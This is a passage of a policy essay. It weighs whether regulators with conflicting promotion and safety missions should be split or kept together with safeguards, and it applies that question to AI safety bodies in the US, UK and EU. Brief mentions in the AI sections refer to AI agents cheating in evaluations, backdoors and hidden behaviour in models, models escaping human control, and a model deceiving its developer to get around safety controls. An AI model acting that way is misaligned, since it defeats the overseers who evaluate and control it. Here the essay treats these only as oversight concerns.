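He disagrees with the agency's critics about the cause. He thinks the agency's internal conflict mattered less than pressure from politicians and the public, who from the mid-1990s wanted more domestic oil to reduce dependence on imports. The Cato Institute says that after the Deepwater Royalty Relief Act of 1995, the agency had a mission to lease more areas and bring in money. Congress had come close to abolishing the agency, so it had good reason to comply. If he is right, a separate safety regulator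 would have faced much of the same pressure.

This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the one it replaces. Political pressure for production could have worked through the agency's structure, since managers responsible for both leasing and safety could trade one for the other. An agency responsible only for safety would at least have had no leasing targets to meet. Carrigan's history shows that the agency faced this pressure and responded to it, but it cannot show how a different agency would have responded.

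There was also evidence of capture. Government investigators found that staff in the revenue group had accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies. At the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, inspectors accepted lunches and hunting and fishing trips until 2007. Many of them had worked for the companies they inspected, and one employee said "they grew up in the same towns". Personal ties like these could have weakened inspections even in an agency with no revenue or leasing work.

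### Why famous disasters mislead

The MMS was one of three regulators attacked at about the same time for having conflicting missions. The others were the US Federal Reserve, which both supervised banks and set interest rates before the financial crisis, and Japan's nuclear safety agency, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. People chose these cases because disasters had happened, and regulators with mixed missions but no disaster got less attention. As a result, the three cases together can make mixed missions look like the obvious cause of regulatory failure.

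Mixed missions are also normal among regulators. In Carrigan's data, 38 of the 49 US agencies that regulated anything (78%) had other functions as well. If that proportion applied everywhere and mixed missions had no effect on the risk of disaster, the chance that three regulators struck by disaster would all have mixed missions would still be about 47%.

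## Should conflicting missions be separated, or kept together with safeguards?

Most US regulators have mixed missions, so a general rule against combining missions would break up most of them. Reformers still favour separation after a disaster. Carrigan and Poole (2015) report in *Structuring Regulators* that dividing the responsible agency was the consensus recommendation after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Japanese nuclear accident, and to a lesser extent after the US financial crisis. Economic theory offers several reasons to separate tasks, but some apply to jobs within an agency rather than to whole agencies, and the theory also suggests ways to keep conflicting tasks together.

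### One person responsible for each task

Holmstrom and Milgrom extended their 1991 model to a principal who divides many small tasks between two equally able employees. They conclude in Proposition 5 that each task should be assigned to just one of them. The principal has to compensate employees for the risk that luck will affect their pay, so if two people share a task, the principal pays for the same risk twice.

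Suppose two rangers split the traffic work and the trail repair equally, and each earns a reward of 0.5 on each measure. If r and s² are both 1, the cost of risk is ½·0.5², or 0.125, per reward, and 0.5 for all four. If one ranger instead does all the traffic work and the other does all the trail repair, each works as much as before and the same work gets done. Only two rewards remain, so the cost of risk falls to 0.25.

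Under Proposition 6, one employee should do the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other should do those that are easiest to measure. If an employee can switch freely between the tasks in a job, the rewards for those tasks must be equally strong, so including a poorly measured task in a job with strong rewards makes the employee's rewards depend heavily on luck.

For example, suppose two rangers split five tasks of equal length. Three tasks have accurate measures, with a noise variance of 0.5, and two have poor measures, with a variance of 2. The ranger who takes three tasks needs a reward of 0.6 on each to complete them, while the ranger who takes two needs only 0.4 on each.

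| Busier ranger's tasks | Other ranger's tasks | Total cost of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 accurate | 2 poor | 0.59 |
| 2 accurate, 1 poor | 1 accurate, 1 poor | 0.74 |
| 1 accurate, 2 poor | 2 accurate | 0.89 |

Sorting the tasks this way also protects work that is hard to measure. A ranger who handles only such work has no better-paid task to turn to, so the principal can reward the other ranger strongly without drawing anyone away from that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that, even if the employees are identical, the one with the hard-to-measure tasks should have less strenuous work and weaker rewards.

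These propositions support separating jobs, but not necessarily agencies. The Park Service could follow them by assigning traffic to one division and wildlife to another. The propositions also imply grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure rather than by purpose. For example, checking fire exits is safety work, but it would belong with other tasks that are easy to count.

Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can divide work, since a worker who produces goods also determines their quality. They also assume that luck affects each measure independently. If the same luck, such as a wet summer, affects two tasks, the principal has a further reason to give them to different people, because comparing the results helps allow for the weather.

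Corts (2007) disputes the idea of sole responsibility, arguing that a manager may do better to hold a team jointly accountable even when each member's work can be measured separately. Each member then bears more risk, but the manager can use richer measures, which eases the multitask problem.

### Tasks that undermine each other

Ease of measurement is only one basis for grouping tasks. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, credits Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) with a summary of three approaches. The first, the multitask model, groups tasks whose measures are of similar quality. The second puts conflicting tasks in separate jobs. The third, the career-concerns approach, favours focused jobs whose tasks need similar skills, so that results reveal more about talent.

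These criteria can lead to different assignments. Estimating how many campers a valley can hold and estimating how many sheep it can support require similar skills, so the career-concerns approach would assign both to the same biologist. But the second approach would assign them to different people if one estimate will be used to argue for a bigger campground and the other to argue against it.

Tasks conflict directly when effort on one makes success at the other less likely, whereas substitute tasks compete only for the agent's time and energy. In *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, Hoppe and Kusterer (2011) tested in a laboratory whether direct conflict calls for two agents. Kusterer's dissertation describes the experiment, in which 474 students at the University of Cologne played merchants and sales agents. Each merchant had two products to sell, each with a 40% chance of selling without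 promotion. Promoting a product cost an agent €2 and raised its chance of selling by 50 percentage points. In the version with conflict, promotion also cut the other product's chance by 30 points.

| | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict: agents promoted both products | 36.7% | 75.0% |
| Conflict: merchant's average profit | €7.50 | €7.20 |
| No conflict: agents promoted both products | 87.7% | 70.0% |
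| No conflict: merchant's average profit | €14.30 | €10.70 |

When the products conflicted, having two agents roughly doubled the chance that both got promoted. A single agent was reluctant to promote the second product because doing so spoiled the first, whereas two agents each cared only about their own product. But merchants paid more in wages with two agents, €8.60 on average instead of €7.20, and the difference in profit was not statistically significant. When there was no conflict, one agent was clearly more profitable.

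The experiment supports separation as a way to get both jobs done, but with a drawback. Its agents worked for bonuses and played only one round, so it is weaker evidence about salaried officials with long careers.

The timing of tasks can reverse the result. *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered* (Schmitz 2012) studies tasks done one after the other, where success at the first makes effort on the second less effective. Suppose effort on each task costs an agent 1, and each task has a 20% chance of success without effort. Effort on the first task raises that chance by 40 percentage points. Effort on the second raises it by 40 points if the first task failed, but only 20 if it succeeded. By Schmitz's formulas, the principal must expect to pay 3.0 in wages if one agent does both tasks, or 3.3 if two agents do one each.

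One agent is cheaper because the principal must offer a larger bonus when effort is less effective. An agent who will do both tasks works hard on the first partly for the chance to earn that larger bonus. If success at the first task instead helps the second, so that the 20 and 40 points are swapped, one agent costs 3.5 and two cost 3.2.

This could describe an agency that builds up an industry and then regulates it, since a bigger industry may be harder to keep safe. But officials on fixed salaries have no larger bonus to look forward to, so Schmitz's result gives little reason to combine those roles. It does show that a conflict between two tasks does not by itself justify separating them.

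### Rival advocates

Tirole asked in 1993 why governments do not act as a coherent whole. Ministries pursue opposing missions, and nobody expects each to serve the general welfare. One of his answers was that advocates for opposing causes produce better information than a neutral official would. He and Dewatripont developed this argument in *Advocates* (1999).

The argument applies when nobody can observe how hard an official has searched for evidence, so the official's reward can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a minister is considering a change to a park's boundary. A thorough search has a 40% chance of finding good evidence for enlarging the park and a separate 40% chance of finding good evidence for shrinking it. If the evidence points only one way, the minister follows it. If the search finds no good evidence, or finds some on each side, the minister leaves the boundary where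 it is.

A neutral official who is rewarded only if the boundary changes has a 40% chance of the reward after searching for evidence on one side and a 48% chance after searching on both. The second search adds only 8 points because it may turn up evidence that cancels the first. Rewarding the official for an unchanged boundary would be worse, because doing nothing would guarantee the reward. Suppose instead that one official is rewarded if the park grows and another if it shrinks. If both search, each has a 24% chance of the reward, and an official who stopped searching would have none. Each has a much stronger reason to search than the neutral official had to search the second side.

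On this view, a ministry of tourism and a ministry of the environment that always disagree may be doing what the government needs. The arrangement depends on a decision-maker above them who will listen to both. It also works badly if one ministry has far more staff, because the decision-maker will then see mostly that ministry's evidence.

Tirole's other answer is to discipline a state-owned company with the threat of a change in control. The company may report to a spending ministry that is sympathetic to its projects, but if it runs a large deficit, control passes to a stricter finance ministry. A similar arrangement could hand a risky industry to a stricter regulator after warning signs. But safety warnings would be a less clear trigger than a deficit, because officials and companies could dispute or hide them.

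### When coordination matters more than clarity

Carrigan and Poole set out the practical case for separation. Staff with a single purpose need less time to work out their priorities and are more likely to treat similar cases alike. Carrigan and Poole also cite work by the political scientist Michael Ting (2002) on how separation can simplify political oversight. Each agency's activities are more visible when there are two, so officials have less room to depart from what politicians want.

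Separation can also hurt performance. Carrigan's formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) weighs staff confusion about priorities against the need to coordinate work. Confusion harms performance in the model, but one agency can still outperform two if the tasks behind the goals require coordination. The need for coordination is also greatest when confusion does the most damage, so a badly confused agency is not necessarily a good candidate for a breakup.

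In the model, some uncertainty about priorities can also be beneficial if an agency is misinformed about which goals politicians value more. For example, a park service that wrongly believed Congress cared only about visitors might do less harm if its staff were unsure of this and still put some effort into wildlife.

The US Federal Reserve used the coordination argument to keep its combined role after the financial crisis. Critics said its focus on monetary policy had led it to neglect bank supervision. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told a House committee in March 2010 that each function improved the other, since examining banks of all sizes informed the Fed's work as a central bank. Bernanke was defending his own institution's powers, but the claim is plausible because both functions use information about banks' lending.

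The 9/11 Commission saw a fundamental need for stronger incentives to share information among the agencies that protected US borders. Splitting an agency can also discourage sharing if each half treats its data as its own.

Some missions are also too closely connected to divide. Biber concludes that splitting an agency is often not feasible. Congress could give timber to one agency and wildlife to another, but they would manage the same hillside, and every decision to cut trees would involve both.

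### What followed two breakups

The breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission is the classic case of separation. From 1954 the commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation in January 1975, while research and development went to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

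In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, and that the regulator was preoccupied with licensing plants and gave too little attention to overall safety. Licences are easy to count, so the separated agency seems to have had a multitask problem of its own. But the review came less than five years after the split, and many of the regulator's staff had come from the old agency, so it cannot show whether separation worked better later.

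Separating nuclear safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power moved the decision about how to balance them to the politicians who oversee both agencies. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 an executive order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. Principals can therefore still press an agency responsible only for safety to act quickly, and they can do so by setting a deadline that anyone can check.

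The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982 to fix poor coordination, has gone through both kinds of reform. According to Carrigan and Poole, the reforms proposed before the 2010 oil spill were meant only to get its revenue and offshore staff to work more closely together. After the spill, the Interior Department did the opposite and split the agency into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau.

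The revenue staff had already worked largely apart from the offshore staff, so separating them probably changed little. Separating leasing from safety was the larger change. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reviewed the safety bureau and concluded that restructuring had not addressed long-standing deficiencies in oversight. For example, the bureau was still using policies from before the spill for its investigations.

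The review shows that some old weaknesses remained after the reorganisation, but it does not prove that the breakup failed. The safety bureau no longer had leasing targets, and the auditors could not know how a combined agency would have performed. A few years without a major spill would not have shown that the breakup succeeded either, because such spills are rare.

The two new bureaus still answered to the same Interior Secretary, and Congress still decided what each could spend. A budget committee that can observe leasing revenue much better than safety has the same multitask problem that the agency's managers had. The committee may also find a safety bureau easier to cut once the bureau's costs appear on a separate budget line.

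Money can shift in this way even when a reorganisation is meant to improve protection. Carrigan and Poole describe research on the Department of Homeland Security, which the US government formed from existing agencies after the 2001 attacks. President George W. Bush gave these agencies new security work without larger budgets, which left them less to spend on their older programmes.

Breaking up an agency may still improve public trust. Carrigan and Poole point out that a visible conflict of goals can damage an agency's credibility, whether or not it caused any failure. Companies and the public may accept a separate regulator's decisions more readily, even if its staff inspect no better than before.

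### Safeguards within one agency

A legislature that keeps conflicting missions together can try to protect the weaker one. The simplest safeguard, which the 1991 model recommends, is to weaken the reward for the measured goal. The agency then gets less measured work done, and the safeguard may achieve little if outside employers still judge staff on the measured task. For example, even if a director cancels a bonus for visitor numbers, a hotel company can still hire the superintendent with the best figures.

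#### Forbidding competing activities

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can encourage a task by removing alternatives to it. Their Propositions 3 and 4 concern an employer who can forbid a private activity entirely but cannot easily limit the time staff spend on it. For instance, a ban on personal phone calls is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of the working day.

Suppose an hour of agency work is worth 1 to the employer. Staff can also do private consulting, which is worth 1.4 an hour to them at first and falls steadily by 0.2 with each hour they do. They keep consulting until additional consulting is worth no more to them than the reward for agency work.

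| Reward for an hour of agency work | Hours of consulting | Value of consulting | Value of the same hours at the agency | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 4.8 | 6 | Forbid it |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 | Allow it |

Employers can give employees with strong rewards more freedom because those employees use it sparingly. When performance is hard to measure, rewards must be weak, so the employer should forbid more. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore see the rigid rules of bureaucracy as a sensible response to poor measurement, not simply as a sign of bad management.

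These propositions are about private activities, so they do not apply directly to a second public mission. Congress cannot forbid the Park Service to serve visitors when the law requires the agency to serve them. But the reasoning supports narrower bans on activities that threaten the neglected task, such as driving in a valley while sheep are giving birth, or inspectors accepting hunting trips from oil companies.

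Bans can do harm because they also stop useful work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best rule may even forbid the more valuable of two private activities if staff would spend too long on it. A ban on informal contact between inspectors and companies could prevent favours but also cut off early warnings of danger.

#### Measuring the neglected goal

A legislature can instead require an agency to develop better measures of the neglected goal. With reliable figures on owls, Forest Service supervisors could have rewarded owl protection as well as timber sales. Biber expects many agencies to resist, because new measures may threaten their established mission and because their staff may come from a profession with other interests.

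A new system for setting priorities can also go wrong. Britain's Financial Services Authority had to keep banks sound and protect their customers. It adopted a framework meant to divide its attention between risks in a technical, value-free way. According to Carrigan and Poole, the framework contributed to the agency's neglect of banks' soundness, which left the agency relatively unprepared for the financial crisis.

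The Bank of Israel's supervisors had the same two missions and came under similar political pressure to focus on the more visible problem, the treatment of customers. They resisted because they saw themselves mainly as guardians of sound banking. The British authority did not see itself that way and wanted to be a world leader in regulation, so it readily shifted its focus to customers. Sharon Gilad, whose research Carrigan and Poole describe, concludes that this left Britain more exposed to the crisis than Israel. The two countries' banks also differed, so comparing them can't show how much the agencies' sense of mission mattered.

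#### Naming a main mission

An agency can also reduce confusion by ranking its goals openly. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation responded effectively to a wave of failures among savings institutions in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Carrigan and Poole attribute this largely to its openly putting the solvency of its insurance fund first.

The drawback of ranking an agency's goals is that the lower-ranked ones get less attention by design. The Food and Drug Administration earned a strong reputation for reviewing new drugs but gave less attention to drugs already on the market. Ranking safety first could keep staff from neglecting it in favor of a goal that is easier to measure, but only if they believe their superiors will keep to the ranking when it becomes inconvenient.

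#### Unpredictable criteria

Staff find it harder to favour one task over another if they do not know which results will count. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this idea in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, only the agent knows which of two tasks is easier, and concentrates on that task under a transparent scheme.

Headquarters could announce that it will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide whether to judge superintendents on visitor work or wildlife work. A superintendent who did only visitor work would have a 50% chance of a bad review, so one who dislikes risk would divide the year more evenly. However, officials would bear more uncertainty and might need higher pay to accept it. The method also requires a usable measure of both tasks, so it cannot help a goal that nobody can measure.

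#### Staff who care about the goal

If staff value the neglected mission for its own sake, they need less reward to pursue it. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak showed in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) that organisations can rely less on bonuses when they hire people who share their mission. A park service could recruit biologists who want to protect sheep even when no committee asks about the animals.

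Staff hired for their commitment to a mission may resist when elected politicians want to change it. Their commitment is also not always enough. By the early 1990s, Forest Service employees thought wildlife and recreation should come first, but they still saw timber as the agency's main goal. Hiring sympathetic staff is most useful when managers also give them some control over time and money.

#### Internal walls

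An agency can separate its missions without splitting into two agencies. It can assign them to different managers, cities or professions, so that few employees face the conflict directly. Separate computer systems can also divide an agency, though usually unintentionally.

These walls bring back some of the problems of a breakup, such as the poor sharing of information at the MMS. Carrigan and Poole describe a study of the US State Department, where conflicts arose partly because the department used different appraisal systems for different groups of staff. Some employees resented this because they thought it diminished their role. But internal walls are easier to adjust than new agencies, because a director can move one team or open one database without a new law from Congress.

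### Checks from outside

Another agency can monitor the neglected goal. Biber distinguishes an "agency as lobbyist", which can comment on another agency's decisions but not block them, from an "agency as regulator", which can block them. He takes the term "agency as lobbyist" from the law professors J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman.

Both rely on the monitoring agency having a different mission. A forestry agency may prefer not to know about owls, but a wildlife agency has a reason to count them. Its findings can help Congress judge the forestry agency or push that agency to improve its own measures. Comments need little enforcement and leave the final decision with the agency that knows the work best, but that agency can ignore them if nobody powerful takes an interest.

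An agency is harder to ignore when it has the power to block decisions. Under the Endangered Species Act, a US federal agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before taking action that might harm an endangered species. The Service then gives an opinion on the likely harm, and members of the public can sue to enforce the law. This saves Congress from watching every project, but Biber warns that the cost of litigation and other procedures might outweigh the benefits.

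The White House's Office of Management and Budget also reviews proposed regulations, weighing their economic costs and benefits. The president enforces its decisions directly, which avoids many lawsuits but uses up the president's time and authority. The check also depends on what the president wants, so a president who favours faster growth could use the same power to weaken safety rules.

Outside review can also create a new multitask problem. In *Regulatory Quality under Imperfect Oversight* (2007), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Matthew Stephenson studied an overseer who can veto new regulations but can see only part of the agency's effort. They found that oversight can improve regulation but also leads the agency to put too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest.

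Suppose a safety agency has ten weeks to prepare a rule and could spend five visiting plants and five writing a cost-benefit analysis. If the reviewer reads only the analysis, the agency may spend eight weeks on it and two on visits. The analysis will be better, but the rule may be worse because the agency knows less about the plants. The review still helps if the agency would otherwise have done neither job carefully.

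### Which conditions favour each design

Separate agencies make most sense when two missions directly undermine each other and need little of the same information. For example, a body that advertises a region's beaches has little to learn from the body that tests their water, and has a reason to play down a bad result. Separation also works better when a profession or a public will judge the new agency on the neglected mission. Otherwise the agency may come to focus on the most visible part of its own work, as the nuclear regulator did with licensing.

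The best structure also depends on what the people who set budgets value. If they value both goals, they can benefit from hearing a separate agency argue for each. If they care mainly about growth, they can underfund a separate safety agency, whereas managers in a combined agency might quietly move some money to safety. Those managers could just as easily move money from safety to growth, so a combined agency protects safety funding only if its leaders and staff care about safety.

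A combined agency has the advantage when both missions depend on the same inspections, data or expertise. Separate divisions within the agency can reduce the conflict for individual employees, as long as someone makes sure the divisions exchange information. The MMS was a hard case because its leasing and safety staff shared environmental studies but wanted different things from them. A possible compromise would have been to share the studies while giving safety staff their own managers and protecting their careers from the leasing side.

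A government can also choose not to assign a new goal to an existing agency. Tirole argued in 2023 that using a central bank to fight climate change should be a very last resort, although he considered the problem existential. Adding a mission is easier to justify when no other body can do the work and the agency receives extra staff for it.

The best safeguard depends on what overseers can observe. Unpredictable criteria work well when both goals can be measured, while weak rewards work well when a goal can't be measured but staff want to pursue it. An outside veto is most useful when a mistake would be irreversible and the law can state a minimum standard, such as not driving a species to extinction. Without such a standard, an agency that can only comment is cheaper and less likely to cause years of litigation, but it needs enough staff to find out what the other agency has missed.

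## Which public bodies both promote AI and guard against its dangers?

In the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea, the officials who test advanced AI models for dangers work inside a department that also promotes AI. Which level of government holds both missions varies. Britain's AI Security Institute does only safety work, but the minister above it is also responsible for AI growth. The European Commission's AI Office has both missions and divides them between its units. The US testing centre has both missions, as does its parent department, so its staff may face the conflict in their own work and in their superiors' decisions.

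### The US Commerce Department

The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business. In July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI technology. The department also restricts exports for security reasons, which gives it some power over AI companies. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order stating that its section on new AI models did not authorise compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that the department turned to export controls ten days later. The think tank considers this and other steps a licensing regime in practice.

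The department's AI testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory whose mission is to promote US innovation and industrial competitiveness. The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

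Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the first change in a statement quoted by ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies. He complained that national security had served as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. Lutnick thus presented testing as both a service to industry and a protection for the country.

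The centre's tasks follow the same reasoning. In its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Its staff are to:

- develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security;
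- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and track the adoption of foreign systems;
- look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

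The last task is promotional, and most of the others concern security. When evaluating risks to national security, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable" ones, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That wording may limit its work on dangers that are harder to demonstrate in advance, such as a future system escaping human control. However, it has done some related work, including research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

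The centre's leaders have also described its work in more promotional terms. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas. The first was supporting AI adoption throughout the US economy, and the second was shaping international conditions to favour American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

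The centre has worked without a statute of its own. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The version published by the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. A law would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but this one would leave it under the Commerce Department.

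### The centre's money and its published measure

The centre is small, with an existing budget of $11 million, about a fifth of what NIST spends on AI, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. NIST's whole AI programme had 93 posts in 2026. The administration asked Congress to give the centre another $16 million and 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. This was the only increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1,847 million to $854 million.

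The administration justified the increase mainly as a way to promote AI. It wrote that the money would accelerate innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's dominance over foreign competitors. The detailed plans include more safety work than this justification suggests. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems' performance, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of the most advanced ("frontier") models, and to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

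NIST attached one performance measure to the request, the number of published reports on testing frontier models.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029–2031, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Reports without it | 4 | 4 | 5 |

This figure measures output, so a report that uncovers a serious danger counts the same as one that finds nothing. It does not record whether a company fixed the problem. It also does not measure promotion, since it would not rise if more businesses adopted AI. NIST gave adoption as one of its main reasons for the money but set no numerical target for it alongside this figure.

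The centre has since stopped publishing its research on the safety of AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The last results that NIST lists include an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre and its parent have also published technical guidance, such as a paper on the statistical validity of evaluations, and NIST lists an agreement to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies buy.

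### Who can overrule the centre's staff

The centre has had little stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The Commerce Department told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the centre's acting director, so the person now in charge of testing also runs an institute devoted to industrial competitiveness. Lutnick, who ranks above Raman, is responsible for both AI exports and AI security.

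The White House also has a growing role. Citing the news site The Information, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in the spring Lutnick invited the White House's director of science and technology policy, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to them. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

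In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a president could help or hinder the centre depending on whether he or she wants a finding published.

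The White House also has an AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reports that Trump gave Clayton the job of coordinating federal efforts to maintain American leadership in AI. Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, have also urged Clayton and Kratsios to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

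That deadline follows a voluntary accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies made safety commitments. The accord leaves most of the safety work to the companies, and Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The task force therefore has a duty from the president to promote AI and at least some part in supervising safety, but the accord gives it no power to punish companies that break their commitments.

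### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Members of Congress want to replace voluntary promises with law, and their main proposals would expand the Commerce Department's safety role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

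| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Newly introduced in the Senate | Revision of a House bill from July |
| Who would check models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
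| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would change the testing centre most. The centre's staff could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. The centre, which is now industry's main point of contact, could then slow the industry down. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

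Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a model's release, so the official responsible for AI exports would also make the final decision on an unsafe model. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) sets out the sponsors' aims. Jacobs argued that no industry should police itself and promised civil penalties for violations. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among them, wanted clear rules and an outside check on companies' work. Beyer spoke of an age of responsible innovation. In the announcement, all three explained why companies need supervision, but none explained why the Commerce Department should supervise them.

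The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The act would control releases most tightly, because developers would need approval to release advanced models. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

The original FRONTIER Act shows how such a regulator could fit into the department. Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive reports of serious incidents, and license and oversee the private organisations that check developers' work. Serious incidents would include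 theft of a model, loss of control over one, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint this officer and could presumably dismiss them. The Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, even if a company used it only internally. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill created the officer's position in a single line of its definitions. The bill would therefore have given the safety regulator wide duties but little legal protection from the rest of the department. Trahan's revised version drops the July bill's limits on state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

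### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The British institute is a safety unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which both promotes AI and guards against its dangers. The UK government set up the institute in November 2023, and its staff study and test advanced models. The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot block a model's release, and it depends on companies to give it access voluntarily.

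The department is also responsible for carrying out the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, which set a target of expanding public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. The technology secretary is in charge of both the plan and the institute and can overrule the institute's leaders on its priorities and budget.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons instead of bias or freedom of speech. He presented the change as a way to unleash AI and grow the economy. His argument resembled Lutnick's, but the institute kept a narrower job than its American counterpart. It is not responsible for opposing foreign regulation or promoting British AI companies.

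The British institute also has more money than the American centre, whose annual funding ABC News puts at $10 million, about one-eighth of the institute's. The institute has published findings on trends in what advanced models can do and results from tests of particular models. In late 2024, for example, it and the American centre jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

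### The European Commission's AI Office

The EU's AI Office both promotes AI and guards against its dangers, and unlike the British institute, it enforces the law. The European Commission created it in January 2024 inside the directorate-general for digital policy. Under the *AI Act* (2024), the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through this office. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and, if necessary, require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

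The office also funds AI research and encourages companies and public services to use AI. When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff and assigned safety, regulation, research and innovation policy to different units. It argued that the office could promote innovation and the benefits of AI while reducing the risks. Reformers elsewhere have proposed this kind of internal separation, but the units share a head, and the Commission makes the formal decisions. A panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model but cannot force it to act.

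The EU's published target for promoting AI is that three quarters of European companies should be using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. On safety, the office's best-known publication is a code of practice from July 2025, which describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. Because the code covers what companies should do, it contains little information about how dangerous any particular model is.

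### South Korea and Japan

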